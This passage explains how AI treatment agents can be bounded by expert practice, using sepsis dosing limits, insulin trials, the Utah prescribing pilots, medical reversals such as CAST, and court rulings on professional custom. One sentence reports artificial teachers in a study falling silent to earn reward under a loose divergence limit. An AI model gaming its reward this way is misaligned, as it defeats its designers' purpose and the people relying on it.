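The hospital studies mostly took their permissible sets from what doctors had done. Designers can also use limits written in advance, ask experts to judge an agent's choices, or test the agent on patients. Experts still write the limits and often serve as the standard of comparison, so an error they share can affect these methods too.

### Three bounds on one decision

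A guideline limit is a numerical bound set by a professional body or expert group. It may apply to the action, such as a maximum dose, or to the patient's measurements, such as a minimum blood pressure. A tolerance on disagreement instead allows the agent to differ from an expert by at most as much as experts differ from each other.

Suppose a patient in septic shock needs norepinephrine and the hospital has all three kinds of rule. The dose may not exceed 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Mean arterial pressure must reach 65 mmHg. The agent's dose must be within 0.10 of the duty doctor's, which is 0.45. Each option below breaks exactly one rule.

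| Agent's choice | Resulting pressure | Dose at most 0.50? | Pressure at least 65? | Within 0.10 of the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 62 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.53 | 68 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.30 and a litre of fluid | 66 | Yes | Yes | No |

A dose of 0.48 would satisfy all three rules. The doctor's own dose would leave the pressure at about 64, which breaks the pressure rule.

An agent can check a maximum dose before it acts, but it can only predict the resulting blood pressure, and some patients won't reach the target at any dose. The tolerance requires an expert who has judged the same patient, and the doses it permits depend on what that expert chose. If the duty doctor had chosen 0.20, the agent could not exceed 0.30, however low the blood pressure fell.

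### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, wrote limits for the AI Clinician. There was no expert consensus to follow, so they used clinical opinion and the medical literature to define four hazards, covering too little and too much of each drug. Each hazard combines a patient's condition with a treatment, and the table shows how often doctors gave that treatment to patients in that condition. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

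| Patient's condition | Hazardous treatment | Doctors' rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 54% |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms of vasopressor per kg per minute | 2.5% |
| Arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 54% |
| Arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 37% |

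Doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more often than not. If a designer treated these patients as one group, any frequency threshold below 54% would allow an agent to leave it untreated too, and a rule of copying the most common choice would require it.

The doctors may have had good reasons for leaving low pressure untreated. They did so more often in patients with less organ failure and lower levels of lactate, which rises when the body is under strain, and in patients who weren't sedated. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some of the patients may also have been dying and no longer receiving active treatment, although the researchers tried to exclude such patients.

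The fourth hazard looks more like an error that doctors share. Doctors were more likely to give large volumes of fluid to fluid-overloaded patients who were passing little urine. Festor and colleagues call this a common decision that may harm patients and may not help their kidneys.

Across the whole dataset of 984,269 decisions, doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. Its rate was lower than the doctors' for three of the hazards, but the difference for withholding fluid was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a value they found by trial and error. The new version made 18,929 hazardous choices, 12% fewer than the doctors.

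That is a modest reduction for limits that the designers wrote themselves. As Zhao warned, a penalty isn't a prohibition. Also, if the retrained program still sorted patients into clusters, a patient with a pressure of 54 could share a cluster with one at 60, so the program couldn't reliably apply a limit at 55.

A designer could forbid the four hazards outright, which would reduce the count to zero. But the agent would then have to treat every patient whose pressure fell below 55, including someone who had chosen comfort care. It would also have to lower the vasopressor dose of a patient with bleeding around the brain whose doctors wanted the pressure high. Handing such cases to a doctor would avoid both problems but would interrupt doctors often, because 12% of the recorded decisions concerned patients with a pressure above 95.

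The study by Festor and colleagues shows that a program can follow expert-written limits somewhat better than doctors do. It does not show whether following them saves lives, because it did not compare patient outcomes after hazardous decisions with those after other decisions. The researchers also list hazards they left out, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure.

### How fast a dose may change

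Limits on each dose can miss dangers caused by the order of the doses. The body clears half of a norepinephrine dose within seconds or minutes, so suddenly lowering the dose can make blood pressure collapse. Suddenly raising it can cause dangerously high pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Doctors normally change the dose gradually.

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, checked whether a learned policy did the same. They retrained an earlier sepsis program that chose among five vasopressor levels, with typical doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors had used all five levels, but a program that treats each decision separately may go from none to the highest in one step.

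They counted the patients who had at least one dose jump of more than 0.75, then trained a modified version of the model. Its inputs included the most recent change in dose, and its training penalized large jumps. The table combines their results with the jump counts for the same 2,160 test patients in Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*.

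| Policy | Patients with a large jump | Share of time on a vasopressor | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 3% | 15% | 7.16 |
| Learned | 35% | 38% | 10.9 |
| Learned, with penalty on jumps | 8% | 24% | 8.07 |

The original policy would have exposed about a third of patients to a change in dose that doctors rarely make, although every dose was one that doctors gave. The penalty removed most of these changes. It also removed about three quarters of the policy's estimated advantage over the doctors, but such estimates are unreliable, and part of that advantage may not have been real.

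In the 2021 paper, Jia and colleagues required sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice" and judged that the modified policy met this requirement, although its rate of sudden changes was still nearly three times the doctors'. The threshold of 0.75 also misses the change from the second level to the highest, which is 0.746 and almost as abrupt as starting from zero.

A strict cap on changes would close the gap, but it would also forbid the jumps doctors made for 60 of the test patients. Some of those patients may have deteriorated suddenly and needed a large increase. Like the 55 mmHg limit, the cap would need exceptions, and somebody would have to decide who may use them.

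The jump limit came from a systematic search for hazards. Two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and one intensive care consultant went through each step of treatment and asked what would happen if someone left it out or did it unnecessarily, late or wrongly. They found six hazards in giving a vasopressor and 19 possible causes of a sudden dose change, from a kinked tube to a doctor accepting the program's advice too readily. Unlike a count of past actions, this kind of search can find dangers that have rarely occurred. The team did not consider the hazard of giving a vasopressor too early, because doctors were still investigating whether earlier treatment is better.

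### Agreement with experts as a test

The tolerance for disagreement can be a fixed number. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* counts a dose as agreeing with an expert panel if it is within 20% of the panel's dose and changes the current dose in the same direction. If a patient takes 28 units of insulin and the panel recommends 30, a dose of 34 units agrees. A dose of 27 units is closer to 30 but doesn't agree, because it lowers the dose when the panel would raise it.

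The tolerance can also depend on how much experts differ. Nimri and colleagues developed a program that adjusts insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, its adjustments agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with each other. A program can meet this standard without much skill, although it seems unfair to demand more agreement from a program than from a colleague.

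The ten doctors chose between 250 and 1500 mL of fluid, and two of them picked at random differ by 417 mL on average. An agent that gives 750 mL differs from them by only 275 mL on average, because its dose is in the middle of theirs. This would be true even if it used no information about the patient. If the agent may give any dose that differs from the doctors' doses by no more, on average, than they differ from each other, it may give anything from about 385 to 1115 mL.

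The worked model, in which b is the shared error and s the standard deviation of the experts' choices, shows when the test fails a better agent. The mean squared difference between two independent experts is 2s², because the shared error cancels out. For an agent that always takes the best action, the mean squared difference from an expert is b² + s². The agent passes only if

b² + s² ≤ 2s²

which means that |b| can't exceed s. If the best volume is 300 mL, the ten doctors have a shared error of 475 mL and a standard deviation of 362 mL, so a perfect agent fails. An agent that gives their average volume of 775 mL passes easily.

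Comparing an agent with a panel can therefore show that it resembles experts, and can catch wild mistakes that the experts don't make. But it can't show that the agent is better than the experts, because correcting an error they share counts as disagreement. In Wahid and colleagues' example, a program that copied the too-tight tumour outlines would get a perfect score.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of language models' medical answers, reports how often physicians agree when they grade the answers. Borgohain and Mariathas report that agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and a model that graded the same answers. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of judgments about whether an answer met a single criterion. They disagreed most about borderline answers and least about clearly good or bad ones.

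Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Physicians judged a criterion to be met 77% of the time, and two graders who answered at random with that frequency would agree in about 65% of cases. The physicians were unanimous in 77.5%. A program that always answered "met" would match 77% of the physicians' grades, so by raw percentage it would seem to agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other.

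HealthBench measures agreement with macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on "met" and "not met". A program that always answered "met" would score about 0.44, while the language model GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 as a grader. The choice of measure can thus determine whether a useless program passes. Even with a good measure, HealthBench compares judgments about written answers, which doesn't show that a patient who followed the advice would do well.

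### What insulin trials measure

Trials test an action by measuring what happens to patients rather than by asking whether an expert would take it. Insulin dosing suits trials because a sensor under the skin can show within hours whether a dose was too high or too low. The usual measure is time in range, the share of the day when blood glucose is neither too high nor too low.

Nimri and colleagues first tried their program for 12 weeks in adults whose physicians used its advice. The patients had less hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose) and more time in range, although the review reports no significance tests. The researchers then ran a six-month randomized trial in people aged 10 to 21 who used insulin pumps. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* reports 108 participants, half treated with the program's guidance and half with physicians'.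 Another review, *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, reports 122. Both found the program's guidance non-inferior to the physicians', and the first also reports fewer severe adverse events with the program.

A new treatment is non-inferior if it is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) describe a test of this in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. They randomly assigned 149 adults with type 2 diabetes in three Chinese hospitals to receive insulin doses set by either a program or senior physicians with more than ten years' experience. Treatment lasted five days.

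Patients in the program's group spent 76.4% of the time in range, compared with 73.6% in the physicians' group. After adjustment, the difference was 2.7 percentage points in the program's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had chosen a non-inferiority margin of 6 points, and the lower end of the interval was above −6, so the program was non-inferior. The trial did not show that it was better, because the interval contained zero.

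Six percentage points of time in range is 86 minutes a day. The researchers had decided in advance that a smaller loss would be acceptable, which is a judgment about what matters to patients and can't come from the data. The result is still consistent with a loss of up to 39 minutes a day or a gain of nearly two hours.

The second review also describes a trial by Bisio and colleagues of a different insulin program, which found no significant difference in time in range among 80 people over three months. Such a finding is weaker evidence and doesn't by itself show that two treatments are nearly equal, because a small trial can easily miss a real difference.

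### Non-inferior is not the same as safe

A non-inferiority trial measures an agent against experts, so its result is only as reassuring as the experts' own results. In Ying and colleagues' trial, the senior physicians' patients were outside the target range more than a quarter of the time. If the physicians' doses were all slightly too low, perhaps because they feared hypoglycaemia, a program with the same fault could still pass. A hospital that tested each new program against the previous one, with the same 6-point margin, could lose almost 30 points over five versions without failing a test.

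The trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, but when 75 patients have no such event, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. The trial also excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, for whom a wrong dose might be more dangerous, and five days is too short to observe the long-term damage from diabetes.

Even so, a trial can reveal things that an agreement test can't. A program may do better than the experts, in which case their disagreement with it is evidence of their own error. It may also look sensible to them and still do harm. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* describes VoiceDiab, which estimates the nutrients in a spoken description of a meal and recommends insulin. In a trial with 12 people, it reduced the rise in glucose after meals but increased hypoglycaemia in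 many of them, a harm that measuring only the rise after meals would have missed.

The results also apply only to the program and its reviewers together. In Ying and colleagues' trial, physicians reviewed the program's doses every morning and adopted 752 of 760. Their agreement suggests that the doses were reasonable, but the trial can't show what would have happened if patients had received the other eight.

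### Doctors who see the answer first

An agent's advice can influence the experts who check it. Nagendran and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe for written cases of sepsis, sometimes after seeing an AI recommendation and sometimes after seeing what other doctors had prescribed. Seeing the AI recommendation shifted the average fluid dose by 90 mL an hour compared with the average without advice. Seeing other doctors' doses shifted it by 70 mL an hour, which was not statistically significant. Adding an explanation to the AI recommendation did not make it more influential.

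Neither long experience nor doubts about AI reliably kept doctors from being influenced. If reviewers see the agent's dose before they decide, their agreement with it will therefore overstate how often they would have chosen the same dose independently. Jia and colleagues' 2021 design addresses this by having the doctor recommend a dose first, then see the program's, then make the final decision. A hospital that kept the doctors' first answers would have a record of the expert spread that the agent had not influenced.

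Doctors can still recognize extreme advice. In a 2025 simulation, Festor and colleagues gave physicians invented AI recommendations, some of them unsafe because the dose was far too high or low. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion are counted. A researcher playing a nurse tried to persuade some of them to change their dose and succeeded only 5% of the time.

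The physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. The labels were fairly uncontroversial, since *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports that doctors who tested the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the labels. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations and ten are unsafe. At these rates, physicians would stop about eight of the ten, along with 287 safe ones. Fewer than 3% of the stopped recommendations would be unsafe, and a busy doctor might start to approve everything. The experiment may also overstate how well review works, because subtler errors are harder to spot than the extreme doses it used.

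### A bound set by rule: prescribing in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the system may choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and that physician review loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

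The list is narrower than the range of treatments doctors prescribe. For severe acne, doctors also prescribe isotretinoin, a drug taken by mouth that can cause serious birth defects. A rule based on their choices might permit it, but a list of treatments applied to the skin doesn't. Patients who need stronger treatment must see a doctor, but the system's worst possible mistake is much less serious.

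The bound is also a legal one. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for 12 months, and only for the activities in the company's proposal. All parties must sign any change to that proposal. The company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm the system causes, and the state does not endorse the technology. Unlike a set learned from records, this bound doesn't shift when doctors change their habits or start following the system's advice. But if one of the listed treatments turned out to be harmful, someone would have to notice and the parties would have to amend the agreement.

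The stages limit how many patients an early, obvious fault can affect, but they are less useful against rare harm. If a treatment seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no case among the first 500 patients, in which case the system would move on to weekly sampling.

In another pilot, a company called Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions, and Utah legally requires a minimum rate of agreement between the AI and physicians. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the agreement rate must be above 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 after they go to the pharmacy, and the rate must be above 99%. The system must pass a patient to a human if it detects pregnancy, suicidal thoughts, mania or severe side effects, or if the patient asks.

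The first stage therefore allows at most four disagreements. A system that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time has roughly a one in eight chance of passing this stage, but almost no chance of passing the second, which allows nine. These thresholds require far more agreement than physicians showed with each other in HealthBench. Renewing an existing prescription is usually an easier decision, which may explain why the state expects so much agreement. But if two physicians working separately would agree on only 95% of renewals, a system could reliably pass only if the reviewers tended to defer to it.

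An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight, however serious it is. Deseret News (2026) reported that Doctronic, the company behind an earlier renewal pilot in Utah, said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would produce 100 disagreements, all of which could be trivial or all of which could be dangerous prescriptions.

In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, in a letter described in Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The company was citing agreement with physicians about individual treatment plans, but most of the board objected to letting the system renew prescriptions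 at all.

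## When most experts were wrong: medical reversals, outcome studies and the law

Utah's agreement rates compare an AI system with physicians, which is reassuring only if the physicians are right. Randomized trials of treatments already in use give a rough idea of how often physicians are wrong.

### How often trials overturn established practice

A medical reversal occurs when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an earlier or lesser form of care. *A decade of reversal* (2013) reviewed every original article that one leading journal published over ten years. Of the 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 reversed it, 138 reaffirmed it and the rest were inconclusive.

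Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13%. But 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which have no established use to reverse. The share is 24% among the other 1,644. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* gives a lower figure for cancer journals.

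| Journals searched | Tests of established practice | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general journal, 2001 to 2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Three general journals, 2003 to 2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Cancer journals, 2009 to 2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

These percentages don't measure the share of medical practice that is wrong. Researchers choose what to test, and they have more reason to test a practice that looks doubtful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 established practices are useless, and researchers test 40 of the useless ones and 60 of the other 900. Then 40% of the tests end in reversal, although only 10% of the practices are useless. Herrera-Perez and colleagues note that editors' choices about what to publish could also affect their count. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of their 396 reversals, but reviews of another 109 were inconclusive, and the remaining 78 had no review.

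A reversal also doesn't require most doctors to have been wrong. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if there was evidence that doctors used it outside trials, even intermittently. Some reversed practices may therefore have been used by only a minority of doctors, but a low threshold for how common a practice must be would let an agent follow those practices too.

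Many of the reversed practices were merely useless, but some did harm. About 10% of stroke patients developed a deep vein clot whether or not they wore compression stockings, but 5% of those with stockings had adverse events, compared with 1% of those without. In heart failure, threading a catheter into the artery to the lungs nearly doubled adverse events, from 11.5% to 21.9%, and did not help patients live longer. Doing less was better in both cases, and presumably some doctors already did less. An agent limited to expert practice could have done the same, but only if it had relied on information other than the doctors' choices.

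### The heart drugs in the CAST trial

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra beats, in which the heart's lower chambers contract too early. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, so many cardiologists reasoned that suppressing the beats would save lives. Two drugs that suppressed them well, flecainide and encainide, reached the American market in 1986 and 1987.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the reasoning. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), it enrolled heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first tried a drug. The US government summary *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* explains that patients entered the main trial only if their extra beats fell by at least 80% and their runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. Investigators then randomly assigned them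 to a drug or a placebo.

*Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) gives the final figures for flecainide and encainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on one of the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early because of the excess deaths, and later stopped testing a third drug, moricizine, for the same reason.

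Individual cardiologists could hardly have noticed the extra deaths. Every patient in the drug group had started as a success by the usual measure, and nonfatal problems such as fainting were equally common in both groups. A cardiologist with 20 such patients could expect 1.7 deaths in ten months instead of 0.7, which would look like bad luck. There were hints of harm, though, since 98% of the 65 university cardiologists who answered the survey in *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985) had seen an antiarrhythmic drug make a patient's rhythm worse.

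*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a smaller trial of lorcainide, a drug of the same class, in which the usual measure was misleading. Among patients with heart recordings in the sixth week, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients who started lorcainide died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. A program that learned only from the heart recordings would have rated lorcainide a clear success.

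### What an agent could have done before CAST

Suppose a designer had built a permissible set from cardiologists' practice in early 1989. In a survey of 252 American cardiologists conducted before the CAST results came out, about half said they gave antiarrhythmic drugs to patients like those in the trial. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, report that the class containing these two drugs peaked at 20% of the market. If that share held for these patients, about 10% of cardiologists would have chosen flecainide or encainide, 40% another drug and 50% no drug. The true share may have been lower than 10%, because the most common first choice was a beta blocker, which belongs to a different class.

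| Rule | No drug (50%) | Another drug (40%) | Flecainide or encainide (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action seen | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| At least 5% of cardiologists | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| At least 20% of cardiologists | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Most common choice only | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Every rule would have allowed the agent to withhold the drugs and avoid the harm, since withholding them was well within the expert spread. The first two rules would also have allowed it to give the harmful drugs. The 20% threshold would have excluded them because they were new and relatively few doctors used them, not because anyone had noticed the deaths.

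Under the looser rules, the result would have depended on the agent's score. If the score counted extra beats, and the two drugs suppressed them best, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would have given those drugs to every patient. Going by the CAST death rates, and assuming the other drugs were harmless, the cardiologists' own choices would have caused about 5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients and the quantilizer's about 48, the tenfold increase its guarantee permits. Calibrating on recorded deaths might have prevented this if the records followed patients long enough and treated and untreated patients were otherwise alike.

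The Food and Drug Administration had accepted much the same score. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) recounts the philosopher Bennett Holman's research on how this happened. The agency and the drug companies held a conference to decide whether a company had to show that its drug reduced deaths or only that it reduced extra heartbeats. The cardiologist who led the expert panel had support from several companies and prevented critical discussion of the theory that extra beats bring on sudden death. The agency required only a reduction in extra beats. The companies then published the same studies several times and hired sympathetic researchers to run seminars for doctors. Yet Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment.

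Leefmann assumes for the sake of argument that Holman's account is correct. If it is, the companies shifted the spread of expert opinion, and a designer who counted prescriptions would have mistaken the effect of marketing for clinical judgment.

Sales of these drugs fell by 75% after the trial, but a permissible set learned from records would have changed more slowly. Suppose their share among these patients dropped at once from 10% to 2.5%, and the database already held three years of records. With a 5% threshold, the drugs would have stayed permissible for another six years unless the designer deleted the old records or banned the drugs by name.

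Doctors may also have overcorrected. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argue that doctors extended the warning to kinds of heart disease that CAST never studied. An agent that learned from practice after 1989 would inherit this caution, whether or not it was justified.

The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is disputed. In the book *Deadly Medicine*, Thomas Moore compared the toll to the losses in a war. Anderson and colleagues found that the national death rate from coronary disease fell steadily both as sales of the drugs rose and as they later collapsed, which they say rules out 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. But 6,000 deaths would have added only about 2.5 per 100,000 Americans to a rate that was above 100 and already falling by four or five a year. A toll in the hundreds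 would not have shown up in such figures, although a trial with 1,498 patients was enough to show that the drugs were deadly.

### Checking doctors' judgment against outcomes

CAST tested a treatment, but outcomes can also show how well doctors decide which patients need one. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied emergency doctors' decisions about whether to test patients for a blocked heart artery. Using data from 246,265 visits to a leading American hospital, they trained a program to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, based on what was known when the patient arrived. Where the program and the doctors disagreed, the researchers looked at what happened to the patients rather than assuming the program was right.

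Doctors tested many patients who had little to gain. Among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved, compared with $46,000 among the fifth with the highest. Yet doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest range of predicted risk. Of the untested patients whom the program rated most at risk, 15.6% died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days. Common decision rules recommend considering a test when that risk reaches 2%.

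Doctors had good reason not to test some of those patients. Taken literally, the program's predictions implied that testing the untested high-risk patients would find 2,738 blockages, about ten times as many as the doctors' tests had found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. When they added the patients' electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity), which the doctors had seen but the program had not used, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients who had an electrocardiogram. An agent that acted on the first predictions would have tested far too many people.

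But the doctors had also missed patients. An electrocardiogram is cheap, and doctors order one at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. Among high-risk patients who received neither a test nor an electrocardiogram, 4.3% died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days.

The most convincing evidence came from comparing hospital shifts. Testing rates varied between shifts, and patients don't choose which shift they arrive on. High-risk patients who arrived on the shifts with the most testing were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived on the shifts with the least. Across all patients, there was no significant difference.

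In this case the better action was within the expert spread, since doctors on some shifts already tested more of the high-risk patients. An agent's ability to copy them would have depended on how its designer grouped the patients. Doctors ordered tests in 2.9% of all visits, so a 5% threshold applied to all emergency patients as one group would have forbidden testing anyone. The same threshold applied only to the highest-risk patients would have allowed the agent to test all of them or none.

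The doctors' shared error also ran in both directions, unlike the single shift *b* in the worked model. Reducing testing overall would spare some low-risk patients a pointless procedure but leave more high-risk patients undiagnosed. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors seemed to judge risk too simply. The model that best predicted their decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors gave roughly the right weight to the facts they used but neglected many others that each mattered only a little.

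Sometimes experts all make the same error because they use the same scale. Radiologists grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. In a group of 4,172 Americans, Black patients reported much more knee pain than others, and the standard grade accounted for only 9% of the difference, so the rest seemed to come from outside the knee, perhaps from stress. Researchers then trained a program to predict patients' reported pain instead of radiologists' grades. On new patients' X-rays, its scores accounted for 43% of the difference.

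The X-rays therefore contained signs of painful damage that the standard grade left out. Radiologists could have agreed perfectly on the grade and all missed these signs, and the program would have scored worse on a test of agreement with them because it found the signs. Using the program's score instead of the grade would have doubled the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement surgery, from 11% to 22%. The study didn't establish whether those patients would benefit from surgery, and the score explained only 16% of the variation in pain.

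### Good actions that experts rarely take

A well-known example of a good action that experts would rarely take comes from the game of Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Its 37th move in the second game startled professional commentators, some of whom suspected a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would choose that move. AlphaGo won the game, and won the match four games to one.

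A 5% threshold would have forbidden the move, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could have played it with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. A limit on KL divergence would have allowed it every time if set to at least ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. But Cohen and colleagues' artificial teachers began falling silent to earn reward under a limit of only 10 nats, so a limit loose enough to allow a brilliant move can also allow a very bad one.

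AlphaGo could evaluate the move without relying on experts because the rules of Go are exact, so it could play against itself any number of times and search ahead from any position. An agent proposing an unusual dose has no exact model of the patient, and a mistake could kill them, whereas AlphaGo risked only losing a game.

A more recent medical example concerns diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which the company's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms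 generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that the system simulates a panel of clinical experts.

These averages don't show how often the right diagnosis lay outside the physicians' spread. If each physician independently had a 36% chance of being right on every case, at least one of ten would name the right diagnosis 99% of the time. If they all solved the same 36% of cases and no others, their answers would leave out the right diagnosis 64% of the time. Specialists, who usually handle such cases in hospitals, might have done better.

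The study also doesn't show that unusual treatment is safe. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients, and a hospital study is planned. A doctor can check a surprising diagnosis with another test before anyone acts on it. An agent could therefore have great freedom to suggest diagnoses but be limited to a much narrower set of treatments.

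### When courts overrule a profession

Long before AI, judges had to decide whether a professional who followed common practice could still be negligent. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient had fractured his hips during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor had given without a muscle relaxant. Some doctors used relaxants routinely, while others thought the drugs were too risky. The judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent for following a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors disagreed. The jury found for the hospital, though relaxants have since become standard.

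This rule treats disagreement as permission, much as a support constraint does. A minority practice is enough, provided that the minority is responsible.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords qualified the rule. A two-year-old boy suffered brain damage after his breathing failed in hospital. The doctor responsible had not come when a nurse called, but said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had. Five experts testified that a competent doctor would have done so, and three that it was reasonable not to. The Lords held that a court may reject expert opinion that doesn't stand up to logical analysis, for instance if the experts never weighed the risks against the benefits. The Lords expected this to be rare, and they found the three experts' view defensible, so the family lost.

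Under *Bolitho*, a practice needs defensible reasons as well as expert support. A hospital database records doses but not the reasons for them, so a program that counts choices can apply something like the *Bolam* rule but cannot apply *Bolitho*. Someone would have to check whether each common action in the permissible set has a defensible justification.

Outside medicine, American judges had already gone further. In 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up the storm warnings in time for the crews to seek shelter. Few tug owners supplied receivers, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held these tugs' owners liable, reasoning that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology. One company did equip its tugs, so the spread of practice included the better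 course, but a minimum-support threshold could easily have excluded it.

American courts have usually judged doctors by the customs of their profession, but in *Helling v. Carey* (1974) the Washington Supreme Court did not. A woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma, an eye disease that a simple pressure test can detect. Experts on both sides agreed that eye doctors didn't routinely test patients under 40, but the court ruled that omitting such a cheap and harmless test was negligent. An AI agent limited to what those doctors routinely did could not have offered the test. However, the court could weigh benefit against risk unusually easily because the test carried almost no risk. It would have been much harder to order doctors to give an untried drug.

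Liability rules also affect whether doctors follow an AI system's advice. In 2019 the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in the journal *JAMA* that the law generally protects doctors who provide standard care, even when an AI system correctly recommended something else. A doctor who follows unusual advice and harms the patient may be liable. For doctors, the legally safest way to use such a system is therefore to confirm what they would have done anyway, which gives up the benefit of advice that is better than standard care.

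Jurors may be less attached to custom than this suggests. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and two colleagues published an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. Accepting advice to give standard care made the doctor seem more reasonable, but rejecting advice to depart from it had no similar effect. Doctors who expect stricter treatment may still keep to custom, though, and the records that later agents learn from will then reflect their caution.

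### Disagreement as a reason for a trial

Courts usually hear about a bad practice after it has hurt someone. A randomized trial can expose it sooner, but a doctor who owes each patient the best available treatment seems to have no right to assign treatments at random. If a trial were ethical only when the doctor had no preference at all, few trials could start, and most would have to stop as soon as the early results favoured one treatment.

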